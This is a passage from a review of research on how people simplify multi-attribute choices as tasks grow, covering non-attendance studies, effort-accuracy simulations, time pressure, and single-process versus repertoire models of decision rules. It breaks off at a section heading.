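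Across the thesis as a whole, people used less demanding strategies as the task became more demanding. Because the tables were square, options and attributes increased together, so the results can't show whether the extra options or the extra attributes caused the change. Peron could have separated the two by adding a table of eight options with four attributes and another of four options with eight. Both would contain thirty-two scores, but they would have the lopsided shapes that Peron wanted to avoid.

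The choice of attributes also makes the results hard to interpret. The small table had the four attributes that a pilot study had found most influential: room type, meal packages, restaurants and hotel services. The large table added four less influential ones, such as the transfer time to the airport. A student who ignored the added attributes may have been overloaded, or may not have cared much about them. The same doubt applies to any study that adds minor attributes to a list of major ones.

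Peron also points out that people can save effort before they ignore any scores. The large table has four times as many scores as the small one, so someone who works the same way on both should need about four times as long. If they take less time, they may have skipped some scores or read each one faster. A researcher who records only which boxes people open would miss the faster reading.

### Attributes that people never look at

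Economists and health researchers call the same behaviour attribute non-attendance, which means ignoring an attribute altogether when choosing. It matters to them because they often use discrete choice experiments, in which people choose repeatedly between options whose attributes vary, and researchers infer from these choices how much people value each attribute. The standard analysis assumes that people consider every attribute. If someone ignored price, researchers can't infer from their choices what they would pay.

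In *Lost in the crowd?*, Spinks and Mortimer (2016) used an eye tracker to test whether people ignore more attributes when they are shown more. The number of options stayed the same, so the study isolates the effect of attributes better than most. Thirty-two staff and research students at an Australian university each answered eight questions. Each question was about joint pain or insomnia, and participants chose a conventional medicine, a complementary medicine or neither. The medicines had three to eight attributes, such as side effects and who recommended them. The number of attributes rose from question to question for half the participants and fell for the other half.

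Spinks and Mortimer counted an attribute as ignored if the person's eyes never rested on it for either medicine. The last column below shows the average share of attributes ignored, calculated from their figures for each attribute.

| Attributes | Ailment | People who looked at every attribute | Average share of attributes ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | joint pain | 100% | 0% |
| 3 | insomnia | 88% | 4.2% |
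| 4 | joint pain | 100% | 0% |
| 4 | insomnia | 78% | 5.5% |
| 5 | joint pain | 63% | 12.5% |
| 6 | insomnia | 56% | 15.6% |
| 8 | joint pain | 53% | 9.4% |
| 8 | insomnia | 50% | 12.5% |

The third column makes the effect look larger and steadier than it is. A longer list gives people more chances to miss something, so fewer will look at everything even if they are just as careful about each attribute. The share ignored was 12.5 percent both with five attributes and in the second question with eight, yet 63 percent of people looked at everything in the first case and 50 percent in the second. The share ignored rose sharply between four attributes and five but did not keep rising after that. With eight attributes, the average person still looked at about seven.

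The sharp rise also coincided with the first use of product labels, in the question with five attributes. The labels put much more information on the screen and may have caused some of the rise, so the table doesn't show that people start ignoring attributes when a fifth is added.

Spinks and Mortimer also fitted an equation that allowed for differences between the participants, the ailment and the order of the questions. They found that the number of attributes on offer was the strongest predictor of how many people ignored. In one version of the equation, the number ignored changes with the number shown, n, by

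0.578n − 0.036n²

Going from three attributes to four adds about 0.33 to the number people ignore, while going from seven to eight adds only about 0.04. The upward trend was statistically significant, but the levelling off was less certain in this version of the model because the squared term just missed significance at the 5 percent level.

These counts underestimate how much people ignored. An attribute counted as seen even if the person looked at it for only one of the two medicines, though comparing them on it requires both scores. With eight attributes, 41 to 47 percent of people looked at every attribute of the conventional medicine, and 38 to 41 percent did so for the complementary one. People can also look at an attribute and then give it no weight, which an eye tracker cannot detect. Spinks and Mortimer also expected the general population to ignore more than their highly educated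 participants did.

Most participants said that all the extra attributes were potentially relevant to their decision, and in general they did not find the information difficult to understand. Only 10 of the 32 ignored the same share of attributes every time, which casts doubt on an assumption in some earlier models that each person settles on a set of attributes and keeps to it. Payne had similarly suggested in 1982 that people might attend to a larger set of information partly at random, and that this could explain why their responses became more variable.

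When people ignore some attributes (non-attendance), a model of their choices may give distorted estimates but predict just as well. Spinks and Mortimer describe a study by Lagarde in which allowing for ignored attributes changed the estimates of what people would pay but not how well the model predicted their choices. Johnson and Meyer had similarly found, for apartment choices, that the model's weights changed but its predictions stayed accurate.

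### Experts, time and similar options

Most early research on task size studied consumers deciding what to buy. Biggs and colleagues saw reasons to think experts would not change their approach as the task grew, and tested eleven experienced bank loan officers. The officers thought aloud as they used an information board to choose among companies applying for loans. As the task grew, they too behaved as if they were using noncompensatory rules more.

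Eleven people are too few to show how common this is among experts, but Peron later studied other groups and found that experts, young adults and older adults all simplified as the task became more demanding. Older adults simplified the most and experts the least, so expertise seems to reduce simplification without preventing it.

The loan officers also used compensatory rules more when the companies had similar profiles. A cutoff does little to narrow the choice among companies with nearly the same debts and profits, because they tend to pass or fail together. The officers then have to weigh small differences against each other. When Biggs and colleagues varied both task size and similarity, the officers behaved as if they dealt with one and then the other. A large set of similar options may therefore require more weighing than a smaller set of very different ones.

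Payne treated time as another part of a task's complexity. In studies by Wright and by Wright and Weitz, people in a hurry gave more weight to negative information. Ben Zur and Breznitz found in 1981 that people under high time pressure made less risky choices between gambles and spent more of their time looking at what they could lose. These results show that people attended to different information, but Payne thought it was too early to say whether they had also changed the rule they used to choose.

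People may also have a reason to avoid elimination even when there are many options. Payne gives the example of someone who chooses by elimination and then learns that the chosen option is no longer available. Elimination doesn't necessarily rank the options, so this person may have to start again, whereas someone who had fully weighed the options could take the next best. Full weighing could therefore take less effort overall for people who expect that their first choice may become unavailable.

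### At what size does the change come?

The table below shows what each study found about the effects of more options and more attributes. A dash means that the study did not test that effect, or that its reported results do not separate it from the other.

| Study | People and task | More options | More attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russo and Rosen | six used cars | mostly comparisons in pairs | – |
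| Payne, 1976 | 18 people; sizes included 2 × 4, 4 × 4 and 8 × 8 | 17 of 18 changed to noncompensatory rules | no change of rule |
| Payne and Braunstein, 1978 | 25 people; gambles | 14 of 25 changed | – |
| Olshavsky, 1979 | choices without risk | changed to noncompensatory rules | same rule, more selective |
| Biggs and colleagues | 11 loan officers; task size, meaning options, attributes or both | – | – |
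| Timmermans | 48 people; job candidates | fewer attributes used, more elimination | – |
| Peron | 36 students in the first study; hotels, 4 × 4 and 8 × 8 | – | – |
| Spinks and Mortimer | 32 people; two medicines or neither, 3 to 8 attributes | – | more attributes ignored |

Both Peron and Biggs et al. found that people simplified more in larger tasks, but neither result separates the effect of adding options from the effect of adding attributes. Sundström's study is the main exception to the pattern in the last column. Peron cites it as evidence that noncompensatory choice is more common when there are more attributes.

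The way people choose changes somewhere between two and "several" options, and the studies do not identify a more exact number. Based on Payne's 1976 results, Peron judged that people still mostly use compensatory rules with four options and four attributes, and that a table with eight of each would strain most of them. Peron also cites a 2005 study by Wichary and colleagues in which a four-by-six table of 24 scores exceeded people's working memory. Other researchers have put the minimum number of options at which people feel strain much higher, at 10, 18 or even 27.

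How the information is displayed may explain part of this range. People using Mouselab have to remember the scores they have seen, so Peron expected them to feel strained with fewer options than people who can see everything at once. Peron also avoided larger tables, partly because people who are completely overloaded might stop using any rule and guess.

A single threshold is even less likely because people differ. In the 1978 experiments, 14 people changed their rule and 11 did not, although all faced the same kind of task. An average threshold would not help a manager much in predicting how a particular colleague will deal with eight proposals, especially if the proposals resemble one another or the colleague can see all the scores on one page.

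## How much effort do the shortcuts save, and how much accuracy do they lose?

People who take a shortcut do less work but may end up with a worse option. They may change rules because they balance the effort a rule takes against its chance of finding the best option. Johnson and Payne (1984), in *Effort and Accuracy in Choice*, note that on this view even a rule that produces circular preferences can be reasonable, because weighing everything takes effort too. To test the idea, researchers need a measure of effort that works equally well for adding up scores and for eliminating options.

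### Counting the steps

Johnson and Payne split every rule into elementary operations, small mental steps shared by the rules. The steps are reading a value, moving to the next one, multiplying a score by a weight, adding two values, comparing two values, finding the difference between them, eliminating an option and announcing a choice. Johnson and Payne wrote each rule as a computer program and counted the operations it used.

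Suppose someone fully weighs plans C and D on safety and cost alone. Following the program, they start with these steps:

1. Read C's safety score.
2. Move to the weight of safety.
3. Read the weight.
4. Multiply the two.
5. Add the result to C's running total.
6. Move to C's cost score.

Six operations for each of four scores make 24. When a plan is finished, the program also compares its total with the best so far. Payne and colleagues give an average of 28 operations for a table of this size, which leaves two for each plan, presumably the comparison and a move to the next plan. With o options and a attributes, full weighing would then take

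o × (6a + 2) operations

This formula also matches the 400 operations they report for eight options and eight attributes, and their average of 160 over all the sizes they studied. Someone who uses equal weights doesn't have to find a weight, read it or multiply by it, so each score takes three operations instead of six, and the full table of four plans takes 56 instead of 104.

The lexicographic rule takes 21.3 operations on average with two options and two attributes, and 172.5 with eight of each. It saves about 7 operations on the smallest choice and more than 227 on the largest.

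Johnson and Payne regard such counts as minimum estimates, because their programs keep only a running result and store nothing in long-term memory. A person may work less efficiently.

### How long each step takes

In *A Componential Analysis of Cognitive Effort in Choice*, Bettman, Johnson and Payne (1988) tested whether these counts predict how long people take to choose. They taught seven adults six decision rules and had them make twenty choices among job candidates in each session, using one rule per session. Each choice involved two to six candidates with two to four attributes each. The researchers stopped at four attributes because people in pilot studies had found larger problems extremely difficult, especially under full weighing.

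The participants used Mouselab, which the researchers had set so that a box opened only if it was the next one the rule required. The researchers could therefore work out how many operations each choice needed. They then fitted a regression equation to the response times, which gave these estimates:

| Operation | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Read a value, including the mouse movement | 1.19 |
| Add | 0.84 |
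| Multiply | 2.23 |
| Compare | 0.09 |
| Eliminate | 1.80 |
| Work out a difference | 0.32 |

The separate time estimates for comparing and eliminating are unreliable because choices that needed many comparisons also tended to need many eliminations. Multiplying, which only full weighing requires, took about twice as long as earlier studies of mental arithmetic had suggested.

With four candidates and four attributes, the same size as the table of plans, full weighing requires 32 reads, 16 multiplications, 12 additions and 3 comparisons. The estimated times for these operations add up to about 84 seconds. Participants took 77.5 seconds on average, compared with 40.5 with equal weights, 26.9 with the lexicographic rule and 26.1 with elimination by aspects.

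The estimates explained 84 percent of the variation in response times. A plain count that treated every operation as equal explained 75 percent, no more than the number of values read explained alone. The simulations described below use plain counts, which Johnson and Payne had defended by showing that they correlated at .97 with totals based on operation times from other research. That comparison did not measure anyone's actual choices.

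Letting the operation times differ between rules did not significantly improve the predictions, so a multiplication or a read seems to take about the same time in every rule. Letting the times differ between people raised the explained variation to 90 percent. In a final session, where participants could choose however they liked, the three for whom arithmetic was relatively slow spread their search less evenly than the other four, as people do when they use noncompensatory rules. Seven participants are too few to establish a link, but such a link would help explain why people facing the same table use different rules.

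Time is also an imperfect measure of how hard a choice feels. Participants rated the difficulty and effort of every choice, and these ratings correlated only .29 with response time. The weighted counts explained 59 percent of the variation in the ratings.

The experiment also leaves out some of the hardest work. Bettman and colleagues gave participants the rule, the weights, the cutoffs and the scores, whereas a person choosing among real plans may first have to decide how much safety matters. Participants still made errors in 12.2 percent of their choices, mostly by picking the wrong candidate, while the simulations apply every rule without error. The published shares imply error rates of about 20 percent for full weighing and 24 percent for elimination, against about 7 percent for the other four rules together.

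### Measuring accuracy

To compare rules, Johnson and Payne measured how far each one gets from random choice towards the result of full weighing:

relative accuracy = (value of the rule's pick − value of a random pick) / (value of full weighing's pick − value of a random pick)

Here "value" means the weighted total. Full weighing always scores 1, and random choice scores 0 on average. Picking an option that is nearly the best still earns credit, which it would not in a count of correct choices.

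The four plans have weighted totals of 57, 58, 70.5 and 66.5, so a random pick is worth 63 on average. Full weighing picks C, which is 7.5 points above that average. Equal weights pick D, which is 3.5 points above it, for a relative accuracy of 3.5 / 7.5, or 0.47. Elimination with a cutoff of 50 picks B, and the lexicographic rule picks A. Both plans are worse than the random average, so these rules have negative scores of −0.67 and −0.80.

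These plans are a hard test for the shortcuts, because the plan with the best safety score leads by only five points and is the worst or joint worst on everything else. One example can't show how well the rules do in general, so researchers have to try them on many different tables.

### The 1986 simulation

Payne and colleagues programmed ten rules and ran them on random tables with 2, 5 or 8 options and 2, 5 or 8 attributes. They also varied how unequal the weights were and whether the table could contain dominated options. An option is dominated if another is at least as good on every attribute and better on at least one. They tested each rule on 200 problems in every combination of conditions.

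The problems were designed to be read in two ways. A score could be an option's rating on an attribute, weighted by the attribute's importance, or a possible payoff from a gamble, weighted by its probability. A later experiment with students used problems generated in the same way, with weights such as .22, .26, .24 and .28 when they were similar, and .03, .02, .09 and .86 when they were unequal.

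The table shows relative accuracy with no time limit. Random choice, the tenth rule, scores 0 throughout.

| Rule | Average operations | Similar weights, dominated options possible | Unequal weights, dominated options possible | Similar weights, none dominated | Unequal weights, none dominated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full weighing | 160 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Equal weights | 85 | .89 | .67 | .41 | .27 |
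| Lexicographic | 60 | .69 | .90 | .67 | .90 |
| Lexicographic semiorder | 78–81 | .71 | .87 | .64 | .77 |
| Elimination by aspects | 82–88 | .67 | .66 | .54 | .56 |
| Elimination, then full weighing | 102–106 | .84 | .79 | .69 | .66 |
| Elimination, then majority | 86–89 | .69 | .59 | .29 | .31 |
| Majority | 140–148 | .62 | .48 | .07 | .09 |
| Satisficing | 49–61 | .32 | .31 | .03 | .07 |

The lexicographic rule offers the best trade-off between effort and accuracy when weights are unequal, achieving 90 percent of the possible gain over random choice with 60 operations instead of 160. Equal weights are nearly as accurate when weights are similar and some options are dominated, but they lose most of that advantage in the other conditions. Elimination followed by full weighing scores between .66 and .84 with about a third less work than full weighing. It is never the best shortcut by much,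 but it never does very badly. The majority rule makes little sense on these figures, because it takes almost as much work as full weighing and is far less accurate.

The accuracy figures for elimination by aspects are less certain than they look. Payne and colleagues give an average of .65 in their text, but the four values in their table average .61. The rule also averages .69 when they limit it to 150 operations, but stopping a rule early should not make it more accurate. The true average with no limit may therefore be somewhat higher than .61.

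### When time runs out

Payne and colleagues also stopped the programs after 150, 100 or 50 operations. Rules that keep a running best, such as full weighing, then chose the best option so far. Elimination and the lexicographic rules chose at random among the options they had not yet ruled out. Full weighing still scored at least .90 with 150 operations and .77 with 100, but it collapsed at 50:

| Rule, stopped after 50 operations | Similar weights, dominated options possible | Unequal weights, dominated options possible | Similar weights, none dominated | Unequal weights, none dominated |
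|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full weighing | .28 | .28 | .12 | .24 |
| Equal weights | .72 | .55 | .26 | .18 |
| Lexicographic | .47 | .59 | .48 | .60 |
| Elimination by aspects | .49 | .65 | .48 | .61 |
| Elimination, then full weighing | .43 | .48 | .27 | .43 |

Full weighing collapses under severe time pressure because it needs 50 operations to evaluate a single option with eight attributes. When time runs out, the program has evaluated only one of as many as eight options and has nothing to compare it with, so it takes whichever option came first. In the same time, elimination has checked many of the options on the most important attribute and may have removed some. Payne and colleagues conclude that when time is this short, it is better to learn a little about every option than a lot about a few.

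They then tested whether people adapt in the same way. In the first experiment, 16 undergraduates chose from sets of four gambles. Each gamble had four possible payoffs of up to $9.99, and all the gambles in a set shared the same four probabilities. Each student saw twenty sets in Mouselab, once with no time limit and once with a limit of 15 seconds, and afterwards played one of their chosen gambles for real money. Students in pilot studies had taken about 50 seconds without a limit. In a second experiment, ten other students had 25 seconds instead of 15.

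| Measure | First experiment, no limit | 15 seconds | Second experiment, no limit | 25 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes opened, with repeats | 35.0 | 16.7 | 37.3 | 23.2 |
| Seconds per box | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Share of time on the likeliest outcome | 37% | 40% | 31% | 33% |
| Search index | −0.22 | −0.28 | about 0 | about 0 |
| Relative accuracy, first half | .63 | .33 | .52 | .32 |
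| Relative accuracy, second half | .61 | .63 | .46 | .58 |

With 25 seconds, students mainly read faster. With 15 seconds, they also concentrated more on the most likely outcome and read slightly more by attribute. Payne and colleagues suggest that people under time pressure first speed up, then leave things out, and change their rule only if that is not enough. The evidence for the last step is weak. Students did spread their time less evenly over the attributes, which is consistent with using noncompensatory rules more, but the change in the search index was small and just missed significance at the 5 percent level. The proposed order is also based on a comparison between two small groups of students.

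Both time limits reduced accuracy at first, but the loss disappeared in the second half of each experiment. Students seem to have learned to choose well in the time they had. Zakay and Wooler, whose 1984 study Payne and colleagues cite, found that people under time pressure were less likely to choose the option with the highest weighted total. Practice may explain part of the difference between the studies. The students' accuracy scores also assume that everyone wants the highest average payoff, so a student who deliberately took a safer gamble would count as less accurate.

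The students responded more clearly to the probabilities than to time pressure. When one outcome was much likelier than the rest, the search index fell from −0.12 to −0.37 in the first experiment and from 0.12 to −0.13 in the second. All the tables had the same shape, so the flaw that Böckenholt and Hynan found in the index can't explain the drop. Effort can't easily explain it either, because unequal probabilities don't reduce the number of operations that the main rules need. They do make the lexicographic rule more accurate and equal weights less accurate, and the students shifted towards the kind of search that was more accurate in the simulation.

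### When the shortcuts fail

Shortcuts lose accuracy when they ignore information that could have changed the result, so the loss depends on how the weights and scores are distributed. The lexicographic rule ignores 14 percent of the total weight when the weights are .03, .02, .09 and .86, but 72 percent when they are .22, .26, .24 and .28. Equal weights are badly wrong in the first case and nearly right in the second.

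A shortcut's accuracy depends on the gambles used to test it, so advice based on one set of gambles can be too general. In 1980, Thorngate tested several rules for choosing between gambles and concluded that people can often choose well while paying little attention to probabilities. Johnson and Payne reproduced his results but showed that his method of generating gambles made the probabilities similar, especially when there were many outcomes. When they made the probabilities less equal, the rule that ignored them lost much of its accuracy, and the rule that considered only the most likely outcome became the best shortcut.

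Removing dominated options lowers accuracy even more. In the simulation by Payne and colleagues, the majority rule falls from .62 to .07 when weights are similar, and satisficing falls from .32 to .03, which is hardly better than chance. Johnson and Payne found similar falls and concluded that much of the apparent success of some shortcuts comes from avoiding clearly inferior options. Once those are gone, every remaining option is better than each of the others in some respect, so the person has to decide how much of one advantage to give up for another, a decision that shortcuts avoid.

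None of the four plans dominates another, so they belong to this harder class, as does any shortlist with the plainly inferior options already removed. A rule that worked well on the original list may do much worse on the shortlist.

The choice of rule also matters more when attributes conflict, as when safe plans tend to be expensive and slow. If safe plans tend to be cheap and fast, almost any sensible rule will find a good one. *Regions of rationality* (Hogarth and Karelaia, 2006) describes a simulation by Fasolo, McClelland and Todd that varied how the attributes were related. When the attributes rose together, equal and unequal weights led to much the same results. When they conflicted, people using equal weights would have needed to consider more attributes to choose well, but with unequal weights a single attribute was enough to capture at least 90 percent of the total value.

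### What if the weights are uncertain?

Full weighing gets a perfect score on relative accuracy by definition, which makes sense if the weights express what the person wants. But people often use attributes to predict something, such as how well a job applicant will perform, and then even the best weights will sometimes lead to the wrong choice. Hogarth and Karelaia therefore calculated the probability that each rule picks the option that turns out best.

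Their simplest case is a person who chooses on one attribute alone. Suppose two applicants take a test, and test scores have a correlation of r with later performance. If one applicant leads by d standard deviations, and both scores and performance follow a normal distribution, the probability that this applicant will also perform better is

Φ( r × d / √(2(1 − r²)) )

where Φ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below the value in brackets. With a correlation of .5, a lead of one standard deviation gives the right choice 66 percent of the time, and a lead of two gives it 79 percent of the time. With a correlation of .8, a lead of one standard deviation is enough for 83 percent.

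Hogarth and Karelaia derived similar formulas for other rules and checked them on twenty artificial environments, which differed in how well the attributes predicted the outcome and how much they overlapped. Each rule had to pick the best of two, three or four options. With three options, where guessing succeeds a third of the time, the shortcuts' average success rates ranged only from 43 to 57 percent. Five of the main rules, including multiple regression, made the same choice about 63 percent of the time.

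The rules differed very little in accuracy when the outcome was hard to predict. They differed most when the outcome was predictable and the attributes were largely unrelated, so that each added new information. In environments with five such attributes, equal weights did best, ahead of multiple regression, a form of full weighing that estimates the weights from past cases and here had only twenty to learn from. A reviewer who has to guess at the weights may therefore lose little accuracy by treating the attributes equally, as long as each one carries separate information. When the attributes overlapped, a single good attribute did about as well as regression, and both did better than the other rules.

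Cutoffs also reduced accuracy. Hogarth and Karelaia tested single-attribute choice, equal weights and regression with both exact scores and scores that showed only whether an option was above or below the median. All three rules produced more correct choices with exact scores. The coarse scores created many ties, which had to be broken at random.

### Why don't more attributes change the rule?

In the early experiments by Payne and Olshavsky, people changed their rule when they had more options but not when they had more attributes. Saving effort alone doesn't explain this difference, because effort grows with both. In the study by Bettman and colleagues, fully weighing four candidates on four attributes took 77.5 seconds, compared with 33.0 seconds for half as many candidates and 39.4 seconds for half as many attributes.

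Johnson and Payne's published operation counts for gambles, in which outcomes correspond to attributes, show the problem more clearly. The table shows how the counts change with the number of options, averaged over gambles with different numbers of outcomes. It also shows how they change with the number of outcomes, averaged over different numbers of options.

| | Full weighing, operations | Elimination, operations | Operations saved | Relative accuracy of elimination |
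|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 options | 62.0 | 9.1 | 52.9 | .35 |
| 8 options | 248.0 | 51.1 | 196.9 | .58 |
| 2 outcomes | 70.0 | 26.0 | 44.0 | .63 |
| 8 outcomes | 238.0 | 29.4 | 208.6 | .32 |

Adding outcomes increases the work that elimination saves by at least as much as adding options does. If people chose strategies only to save effort, they should have switched to elimination in both cases.

The last column, which covers gambles with similar probabilities and some dominated options, suggests why they didn't. Elimination saves more work as either options or outcomes increase, but its accuracy relative to random choice rises with more options and falls by about half with more outcomes. A person who cares about both effort and accuracy therefore has a good reason to switch when options increase, but a much weaker one when outcomes increase. Similarly, the accuracy of the rule that considers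 only the most likely outcome falls only from .75 to .72 between two and eight options, but from .88 to .57 between two and eight outcomes.

This explanation has limits. The version of elimination in these figures ignored probabilities. Payne and colleagues found that a version starting with the most important attribute was much more accurate, but they did not publish its accuracy for each table size. The early experiments were also not designed to test the explanation. If it is right, people should be most reluctant to switch when all the attributes matter about equally. They should switch more readily when one attribute matters far more than the rest, because the accuracy of considering only the most likely outcome then falls only slightly, from .91 to .87.

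People may also have kept their rule because they could ignore minor attributes rather than switch rules. None of the ten rules in the 1986 simulation covers this shortcut. By the formula for full weighing, comparing two options takes 148 operations with twelve attributes but only 52 with four. If the other eight carry little weight, ignoring them reduces accuracy only slightly.

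## Do people switch between rules, or adjust a single process?

Researchers who report that people move from full weighing to elimination usually assume that a person knows several rules and picks one to suit the task. On this repertoire view, someone who fully weighs two plans but eliminates among eight has switched rules. Other researchers think the person uses the same process both times and changes only its settings, such as how much evidence they need before deciding.

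### Picking a rule from a repertoire

The psychologists Beach and Mitchell proposed in 1978 that people compare costs and benefits before they start. Rieskamp (2008), in *The importance of learning when making inferences*, describes the idea. Each rule has some probability p of leading to the right choice, and the more accurate rules tend to cost more effort. The person uses the rule with the highest net benefit:

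net benefit = p × value of a right choice + (1 − p) × value of a wrong choice − cost of using the rule

Suppose a right choice is worth 100 points and a wrong one nothing, and that full weighing is right 90 percent of the time and elimination 70 percent. With two plans, the effort might subtract 10 points from weighing and 5 from elimination, so weighing wins by 80 to 65. With eight plans, it might subtract 40 from weighing and 10 from elimination, so elimination wins by 60 to 50. People should therefore switch to elimination as soon as the extra effort of weighing exceeds the value of its extra accuracy. More attributes would cause a switch only if elimination stayed accurate enough, which the simulations give some reason to doubt.

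The main objection to the idea that people switch between rules is that choosing a rule also takes effort. The person needs a rule for comparing the rules, then a way to choose that rule, and so on without end. Lieder and Griffiths (2017), in *Strategy Selection as Rational Metareasoning*, add that a complete comparison of the rules would usually take much longer than applying the most accurate one.

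One answer is that people learn from rewards which rule to use. Rieskamp and Otto (2006) proposed in *SSL* that each rule has an expectancy, a running score that increases with each payoff the rule earns. The probability of using a rule is its expectancy divided by the sum of all the expectancies. In their four experiments, once people had received enough feedback, the rule that performed best also best predicted their choices.

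Rieskamp applied the theory to an experiment by Newell, Weston and Shanks in which the two accounts predict different behaviour. Twenty-four people each made 180 choices between two company shares with six yes-or-no attributes. Seeing an attribute cost 1 penny and a right choice earned 7 pence, so someone who bought all six could make at most 1 penny, while guessing earned 3.5 pence on average. Anyone who compared costs and benefits in advance would have ruled out buying all six, yet Rieskamp estimated that 14 of the 24 people began with a preference for full weighing. The average starting probabilities were .59 for full weighing and .41 for take-the-best, a lexicographic rule that starts with the most reliable attribute.

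The rules' starting scores totalled 126 pence on average, the amount earned for 18 right answers. Ten successful uses of take-the-best would add 70 pence to its score and raise the probability of using it from .41 to .62. The fitted theory assigned an average probability of .71 to the choices people made, compared with .5 for guessing. Rieskamp cautions that nobody observes the rules themselves, and that a model without separate rules might fit better.

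In this theory, people learn what works on average in a setting, so apart from any preference they bring with them, a larger table changes their rule only after feedback. The theory therefore has trouble explaining why someone would switch rules the first time they face eight options. In many choices, such as choosing a flat, people also get no score for choosing correctly.

Lieder and Griffiths offer another reply. In their model, people learn to use visible features of a problem, such as the number of options, to predict how good a decision each rule will produce and how long it will take. They then choose the rule with the best predicted result after subtracting a penalty for the time it takes. The prediction is only a weighted sum of features, which Lieder and Griffiths think the brain could compute in a fraction of a second. This stops the regress, because the last step is a learned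 response that needs no further deliberation. It also lets people switch rules as soon as a table grows, if they have experience with similar tables.

Lieder and Griffiths taught 100 people two ways of sorting numbers. One works quickly on short or nearly sorted lists, and the other is better for long lists in nearly reverse order. Participants had practised on reversed lists of at most 16 numbers, but they still chose the better method for long reversed lists 82 percent of the time. Rieskamp and Otto's theory and two others had predicted that people would fail to match the method to the list. The result is good evidence that people use the features of a problem to decide how to tackle it. It is weaker evidence that people have a repertoire of rules for making choices, since the experimenters supplied both methods and sorting numbers involves no trade-offs between attributes.

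People can also work out new procedures. In He and Lieder (2024), *Experience-driven discovery of planning strategies*, 349 people planned routes through a maze in which the best strategy was one they were unlikely to know. They used it in 0.79 percent of trials at the start and 28.57 percent after 120 trials. A model that chose from 79 ready-made strategies best described fewer than 1 percent of participants, whereas models that gradually adjusted the weights of many features best described 61 percent. The ready-made list lacked the best strategy, although it contained a close approximation. If people change their procedure by small adjustments, it becomes hard to distinguish switching rules from adjusting one process.

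### A threshold that moves

Lee and Cummins (2004), in *Evidence accumulation in decision making*, treat take-the-best and full weighing as two extremes of one process. A person choosing between two options reads the attributes from most to least reliable, keeps a running total of the evidence and stops when one option is far enough ahead.

Suppose three attributes point to the better option 90, 80 and 75 percent of the time. In the model, the evidence from each attribute is its log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which gives 2.20, 1.39 and 1.10. If the first attribute favours option A and the other two favour B, the running total for A is 2.20, then 0.81, then −0.29. Someone with a threshold of 2 stops after one attribute and chooses A. Someone with a threshold of 3 reads all three and chooses B.

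If the added attributes are less reliable than the existing ones, a person with the same threshold may stop before reaching them. They would then ignore more attributes without changing their rule, much as Olshavsky found. But the model covers only two options, so it makes no prediction about the stronger finding that people change rules when there are more options.

Newell, Collins and Lee (2007), in *Adjusting the Spanner*, compare a single process to a spanner with adjustable jaws, which people can use without having to choose between tools. They report that the model matched 84.5 percent of choices in Lee and Cummins's experiment. In their own experiment, 47 students learned from feedback to judge which of two women was more likely to belong to a secret society, using six items of clothing. The students then made 40 choices on which take-the-best and full weighing disagreed, half from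 written descriptions and half from pictures.

| Model | Choices matched |
|---|---|
| Everyone uses take-the-best | 53% |
| Everyone uses full weighing | 46% |
| Each person has a low or a high threshold | 70% |
| Each person's threshold can differ between text and pictures | 87% |

Part of this advantage is built in, because the researchers sorted people into low and high thresholds using the same choices that the model then had to match. The last model still did best on a measure that penalises extra flexibility. But the researchers couldn't explain why thresholds moved. Of the nine students who clearly changed, five used take-the-best for text and full weighing for pictures, and four did the opposite. A threshold model therefore still has to explain what sets the threshold, much as a rule-switching model has to explain how people select a rule.

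### Weighing without effort

Glöckner and Betsch (2008), in *Multiple-Reason Decision Making Based on Automatic Processing*, question whether weighing many attributes is slow, because people in their experiments chose quickly when they could see the whole table at once. Their model is a network with a node for every option and every attribute. Activation passes back and forth along the links until the network settles, and the person chooses the option with the most activation. One setting controls how strongly the more reliable attributes dominate, so changing it can make the same network behave more like a lexicographic rule or less like one.

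The time a choice takes then depends on how well the information agrees. Adding an attribute that supports the leading option can speed up the choice, whereas someone who multiplies and adds step by step always needs longer to include another attribute. By the same reasoning, extra options should do little harm when everything is visible, but more when people have to uncover each score.

In *Intuitive and deliberate decisions can be accounted for by the same cognitive process model*, Forst and Glöckner (2026) tested the network on 128 people. Each made 60 choices between two stocks, using forecasts from four experts whose past accuracy was shown on the screen. The researchers told 67 of them to decide quickly and intuitively and 61 to take their time. The slower group took 9.2 seconds per choice and chose correctly 91 percent of the time, compared with 5.6 seconds and 87 percent for the faster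 group.

Forst and Glöckner then looked for the model that best explained each person's choices, decision times and confidence together. The network was best for 59 percent of people, full weighing for 28 percent and simpler rules for 13 percent. These shares did not differ significantly between the groups. The network's predictions correlated only about .25 with an individual's decision times, and full weighing predicted confidence slightly better than the network did (.35 against .33). People had only eight plus or minus signs to take in, so the experiment can't show whether they could integrate a table of 64 scores in the same way.

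### Many small comparisons

*Multialternative Decision by Sampling* (Noguchi and Stewart, 2018) presents a third single-process model, designed for choices among more than two options. It assumes that people compare two options on one attribute at a time and give a point to the winner. A lead of 10 percent earns the point half the time and a lead of 20 percent almost always, but no lead earns more than one point. In the model, people compare similar options more often, and they stop when one option's score is far enough above the average. They don't need a common scale for safety and cost, because each comparison uses only one attribute.

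An added option can therefore change the outcome even if nobody would choose it. Suppose we add to the four plans a plan E that scores 70 on safety, 35 on cost, 70 on speed and 50 on reversibility. Plan C beats E by at least 20 percent on every attribute. Plan D clearly beats E only on cost and reversibility, so adding E helps C more than D. Under full weighing, adding E would not affect the choice between C and D.

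The number of possible comparisons also grows quickly, from 6 with three options and two attributes to 24 with four of each and 224 with eight of each. With Noguchi and Stewart's settings, a decision takes about 2.5 comparisons in the smallest case. Unless that number rises steeply, people will leave most of a large table unused, without having switched to elimination. They may also overlook an attribute that describes only one of the options, because they would have to recall something to compare it with.

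Noguchi and Stewart tested the model on consumer choices with two or three options and two attributes. They recruited 503 people but excluded 150 who had chosen a plainly inferior option in a check. The remaining 353 showed the attraction effect, in which an inferior option makes people more likely to choose the better option it resembles, and the compromise effect, in which people favour an option between two extremes. The model reproduced both effects, but its predictive accuracy was indistinguishable from that of two rival models.

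A good fit to choices is weak evidence for any of these processes. In Forst and Glöckner's experiment, even the equal-weights rule matched 81 percent of choices. The same problem arises with larger sets in Johnson and Meyer's apartment study, where a compensatory model stayed accurate while its weights shifted. The shifting weights could mask a switch to a new rule, as supporters of a repertoire can argue, or reflect the adjustment that supporters of a single process expect.

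### Two formal models from 2026

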